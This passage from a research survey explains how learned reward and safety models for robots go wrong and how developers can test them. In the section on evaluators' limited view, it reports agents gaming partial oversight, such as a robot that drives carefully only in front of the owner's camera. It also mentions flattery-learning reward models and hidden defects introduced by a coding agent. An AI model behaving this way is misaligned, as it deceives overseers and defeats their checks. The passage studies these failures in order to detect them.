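The mentor also has to answer before the agent's next action, and a car at 100 km/h travels 6 to 22 metres during a person's usual reaction time. SABRE gives the owner more time by saving its questions until the episode ends, but the agent then needs a safe way to finish the episode without the answers.

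If there is no mentor, the agent may be able to do nothing when it is unsure. Sarah Liaw and Plaut studied this case in work presented at a 2026 conference. At each step, the agent can abstain, for a reward of zero, or follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. Their algorithm always abstains outside a region around familiar situations. Inside the region, it divides situations into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the results show that the policy is harmful there.

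They also prove that even with this kind of caution, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret approaches zero if every situation is far from the familiar ones, because acting might be disastrous and the agent learns nothing by abstaining. Even within the trusted region, the agent learns which actions are harmful by taking them and suffering the harm. Their model still assumes that the agent can make up for any single loss if it runs for long enough.

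## Checking where the learned model may be wrong

An agent that asks for help when it is unsure won't ask about mistakes its model is confident about, so somebody has to look for them. No single check will find them all, because some arise even when every answer is correct and others come from wrong answers.

### Two rewards that fit the same answers

Suppose the stairwell is the only place in the delivery robot's building with a handrail. A reward function that penalises drops and one that penalises handrails score every trip in this building identically, so no number of answers from the owner can distinguish them. The robot then moves to a building with a ramp that has a handrail and a loading dock that has none. It takes the ramp under the first reward function, but under the second it avoids the ramp and drives off the dock.

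*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) formally describes this kind of ambiguity. If two reward functions lead to the same preferences between trajectories, no amount of preference data can distinguish them. The ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome, which is why the handrail rule would have been good enough if the robot had never moved.

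Ambiguity can also matter in a familiar building. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example of a choice between a safe action and a risky one, which the delivery robot also faces. Suppose its owner compares finished trips without error, preferring a successful short trip to a long one, and a long one to a fall. That order is the same whether the robot loses a further 10 points for a fall or a further 200. But the short route, with its one-in-ten chance of a fall, is worth 4.2 points on average in the first case and −14.8 in the second, while the long route is worth 2 in both. The owner can resolve the ambiguity by judging the choice of route instead of the outcome. If they would send the robot on the short route past the stairs, knowing that it falls one time in ten, the penalty for a fall can't be 200.

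A developer can look for ambiguity by planning a route in the new building with each reward model in an ensemble, then asking the owner about the places where the routes differ. The models may all rely on handrails, though, so it probably helps to train some of them without certain inputs. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a robust way to act when several rewards remain possible, which a developer can use if nobody can answer more questions.

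### Telling values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an agent could learn if it already knew what a person would do in every situation. They divide the person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. The agent knows only the resulting policy, $p(R) = \pi$, and very different pairs can produce it:

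| What the person values | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| A sensible reward function $R$ | Fairly well, with some human biases |
| Nothing at all | Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward |
| Doing exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| The opposite of $R$ | Chooses as if the reward had its sign reversed |

The usual response is to pick the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. The second and third explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour. The fourth is about as simple as the first, because it only adds two minus signs. They argue that a realistic account is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would also have to specify how strong each bias is. This last claim is a conjecture, and the results assume a reasonable programming language.

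In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a strong hand and decides to call. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confident play that he is ahead. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, and both explain the call. If an agent can't rule out any reward function, then for any policy it follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible.

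Comments have the same problem, even though the owner is telling the robot what is dangerous, because making a comment is also a form of behaviour. In Jeon and colleagues' formula for human choices, the probability of each answer depends only on the product of the reward and $\beta$, the person's reliability. Someone with $\beta = 0.2$ and reward $r$ is therefore as likely to give any answer as someone with $\beta = -0.2$ and reward $-r$, who tends to choose what they like least. The designer excludes the second person by assuming that $\beta$ is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it can't come from observation alone.

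People rarely call a route dangerous because they want the robot to take it, so safety comments remove the worst of the ambiguity about what the owner wants, but some remains. If the owner labels a trip across a wet floor "safe", they may not mind a skid, or they may not have seen the water. Also asking whether the wheels will grip there can show which is true, because somebody can check the answer by testing the floor.

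### Slips and shared mistakes

Extra labels are a good way to correct random mistakes. If five people each mislabel a clip 20% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only 6% of the time. But extra labels don't help when everyone makes the same mistake, such as overlooking the water.

A reward model is also more likely to learn mistakes that many labels share. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that a simple but undesirable rule, such as flattering the user, can account for many labels, which makes a language model more likely to learn it. The paper proposes including a description of the evaluator during training and replacing it afterwards with a description of an ideal evaluator. However, someone must know about a mistake to describe it.

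People can disagree with a benchmark's reward without being wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human preferences about a simulated robot hand contradicted the benchmark's reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in another. It treats these contradictions as noise, but purely random answers would contradict the reward only half the time, so people may have been judging something else. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives a possible reason. Five volunteers compared clips of robots, and in some pairs most of them preferred the clip with the lower return because the other robot looked clumsy, even though both returns were on the screen. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, which simulated evaluators didn't do.

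A developer can search for biased labels by estimating how much each one influences the model's predictions on a small set of carefully chosen examples. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applied this method to a public dataset of preferences between chatbot responses. Four annotators, two of them authors, then checked the labels ranked most suspicious. In the search for a bias towards long responses, 47 of the top 100 labels were wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. For a bias towards flattery, the figures were 55 and 33. This uses an expert's time much better than rechecking labels at random, but it finds only the kinds of bias that the chosen examples represent.

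### People miss what they rarely see

A careful robot produces few unsafe clips, and people often miss rare things. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the original experiment on this effect found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. At the 30% rate, a person checking 10,000 clips with 100 unsafe ones would miss 30 of the unsafe clips, compared with 7 at the lower rate.

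*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people didn't become significantly worse at distinguishing them from other things, but they became much more reluctant to report one. Professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ significantly from novices. The average effect may be exaggerated, since there were signs of publication bias.

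People miss even obvious dangers more often when dangers are rare. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) analysed drivers' judgements of road videos lasting a third of a second. Drivers who received feedback missed even the most dangerous hazards at least twice as often when only 4% of videos contained a hazard as when half did. The effect was weaker without feedback, which is somewhat reassuring because a person labelling a robot's behaviour usually isn't told whether they were right.

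Mixing known examples of unsafe states into the clips people judge can help them notice rare dangers. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays that always contained one and pointed it out afterwards. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. Clips of falls down stairs may therefore do little to help people notice open hatches. With known examples of every danger, a developer can also measure how many each person misses, which isn't possible with ordinary labels alone. Asking people to judge clips with low predicted reward helps as well, because it makes unsafe clips less rare among those they see.

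### Dangers outside the evaluator's view

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how well people notice hidden defects in an AI agent's work. They asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking people how sure they are would be a poor way to find bad labels. Time spent was more informative, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

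These participants could have found the defects by looking harder. Sometimes the evaluator can't see the evidence, and the agent can learn to exploit this. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) describes an evaluator who only partially observes each trajectory. It cites a 2024 result by Lang and colleagues that an agent can raise the return the evaluator sees without serving the true objective. For example, if the owner watches through a corridor camera, the robot may learn to drive carefully in front of it and scrape the walls elsewhere.

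The reward model can make this worse if it has more information than the person did. Suppose it reads the robot's bump sensor, but the owner saw only the video and labelled the trip "safe". The model then learns that bumps are safe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests training the reward model only on what the person saw. This keeps the model from learning that bumps are safe, but it doesn't reveal that the robot hit a wall.

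People may also give feedback before the consequences appear. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a different problem from having a restricted view, because a person who sees everything may still mispredict what will follow. It proposes simulating the consequences and showing them to the person before asking for feedback. This requires a simulator that can predict them.

Some dangers don't show on video, like the overheated wax in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Adding evaluators wouldn't help detect them, and the evaluators' agreement would be no evidence of safety. People discover the mistake only when something goes wrong on a trip that everyone approved, or when another instrument, such as a thermometer, records what they can't see.

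### Learning the wrong feature

Even perfect answers can produce a bad reward model. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, published the first systematic study of this problem. They recorded 324 trajectories of a simulated robot for each task, ranging from expert to completely random behaviour. A program compared every possible pair using the true reward, which gave 52,326 error-free answers. A small neural network learned a reward from these answers, and a standard algorithm then trained a robot on it:

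| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly every recorded approach came from in front of the person's face. The reward model learned to give higher rewards for a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, rather than a smaller distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past it and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement happened to correlate with slightly higher rewards in the recordings, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

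Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. But leaving out information about the food, which was relevant, cut the feeding robot's success rate from 97% to 4%. A designer should therefore give the reward model everything the person's answers depended on and as little else as possible.

When the simulated evaluator made occasional mistakes, the learned policies did much worse, even though the models' accuracy, the usual test, stayed high. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

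Tien and colleagues also tried two obvious remedies. They penalised the robot for leaving familiar states, using a network trained to recognise them, but the robot exploited that network's mistakes too. They then collected new comparisons of the robot's latest behaviour over 50 rounds, but its performance remained poor. In the scratching task, an extra input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch did help. This gives the model part of the answer, which a designer can do only for features they already know are important.

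The problem doesn't arise in every task. In a simple running task, where the true reward depended almost entirely on speed, the larger datasets produced a reward model that ranked behaviour roughly correctly. These results are also old and come from small networks, but later work still treats the problem as open. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies it under the name "reward confusion". *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to comparisons that resemble what the current policy does. If the robot now crosses doormats ten times as often as it did in the recordings, each comparison involving a doormat counts about ten times as much. This reweighting can't correct the model's errors about doormats if the recordings contain none.

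### Small errors and bad policies

Suppose the robot can choose among 1,000 routes. Its reward model scores 999 of them perfectly, and the best of these is worth 6. The last route crosses the loading dock and is worth −200, but the model gives it a score of 10, so the robot always chooses it. If a developer tests the model on every pair of routes, it is wrong on only the 999 pairs that include the dock route, out of 499,500. Its accuracy is 99.8%, and its average error is 0.21 points per route.

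More comparisons of the same kind would only confirm the 99.8%. The trouble is that the developer measured the error on one set of routes and the robot then chose its own. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a bound that includes this difference:

$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_r) \le \frac{\beta}{2} \; C \; \mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(h - r)$$

Here $h$ is the human's reward, $r$ is the learned reward, and $\pi_h$ and $\pi_r$ are the policies that result from training on each. The left side is how much the agent loses by using the learned reward. The term $\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(h-r)$ is the variance of the model's error over the behaviour $\rho$ that people judged, and $\beta$ sets how much weight training gives to reward relative to staying close to the starting policy. The coverage $C$ is the largest factor by which any behaviour becomes more common than in $\rho$ under $\pi_h$, $\pi_r$, or any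 policy trained on a mixture of the two rewards.

If the robot always takes a route that made up a thousandth of the data, $C$ is at least 1,000. If no route becomes more than twice as common, $C$ is at most 2 and the guarantee is at least 500 times tighter. A developer can improve the guarantee by reducing the error, training less aggressively, or asking experts about behaviour that the robot may adopt later. Because the bound grows with $C$, a low average error is reassuring only for a policy that stays near the data, although an upper bound can't show that a particular policy is bad.

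Research on language models has found further problems with relying on accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, the more accurate reward model can improve a policy much more slowly than the less accurate one. This happens when the more accurate model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy currently produces, which leaves the policy little to learn from. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard test for reward models, was negatively correlated with how much the trained language models improved. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted improvement substantially better.

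### Counting missed dangers

Accuracy is even less informative when unsafe states are rare. Consider two safety models and 10,000 states, of which 1% are unsafe:

| | Unsafe states caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything safe | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 99.0% |
| Catches most dangers | 90 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 | 96.9% |

The first model is more accurate but useless. Developers should therefore report the share of unsafe states that the model misses separately from the share of safe states that it wrongly flags. RLSF's segment labels mostly cause false alarms, which matter much less than missed stairwells. For programs that use computers, *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats an automatic evaluator's approval of a failure as worse than its rejection of a success. Approving a failure reinforces the wrong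 behaviour, while rejecting a success mainly slows learning. The evaluator's error rates also differed between operating systems, so a single overall figure would not have shown where it performed worst.

Measuring the share of unsafe examples a model misses requires many unsafe examples. A model that misses a quarter of them would still catch all 10 in a sample of 10 about 6% of the time. Even a model that classifies every trip correctly may underestimate how bad the worst ones are, as the plain Bradley–Terry cost models did.

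*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the developer limit the share of unsafe states that a warning system misses. A person watches a few runs and stops the robot whenever they think it has reached an unsafe state. The system then warns if a new state looks too similar to the recorded unsafe ones. In basic conformal prediction, the developer sets aside some unsafe examples, say 19, and uses the lowest danger score among them as the warning threshold. If the next unsafe state comes from the same source, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold and triggering no warning. The paper's version doesn't need to set any unsafe examples aside, which is useful when there are few. But the limit doesn't cover dangers the person overlooks, and it may not hold once the robot starts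 behaving differently.

### Testing the policy

A developer should also use an optimiser to find states that the model scores highly, and test the model on those. ReQueST's reward-maximising queries do this during training, but a final test needs a new, preferably stronger, search whose results weren't used to train the model. A person should judge the states it finds, because a high score doesn't prove that the model is wrong, even if other models score the state differently. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* points out that all the models may score the same response highly, but to different degrees.

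This kind of test can prove that a model has a dangerous flaw, but it can't show how often the robot will run into it. For that, the developer has to run the finished policy in typical conditions and count the failures. Suppose the robot completes 300 independent trips without one. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still do this about 5% of the time:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

If a robot makes 300 trips without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1%. At that rate, a robot that makes 50 trips a day could still fail every other day. With $n$ trips and no failures, the upper limit is about $3/n$, so showing that the robot fails less than once in 10,000 trips takes about 30,000 trips without a failure. If one of the 300 trips fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

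The calculation assumes that the trips are independent and resemble those the robot will make in use. Three hundred trips down the same dry corridor are little evidence that the robot is safe in a wet one. The calculation also assumes that the developer didn't keep testing new versions until one passed. If 20 versions of the robot each fail on 1% of trips, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them completes 300 trips without a failure.

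When a policy fails, Tien and colleagues' experiments suggest a quick way to find the cause. The developer uses the learned reward to score both the robot's behaviour and good behaviour, such as an expert's. In the reaching task, the spinning robot scored 45.0 and the robot trained on the true reward scored 3.4, so the reward model was at fault. In the running task with the largest dataset, the failing robot scored 191 and the good one 816. The reward model had ranked them correctly, but the learning algorithm hadn't found the better behaviour. Asking the owner more questions could help when the reward model is at fault, but would waste their time when the learning algorithm is.
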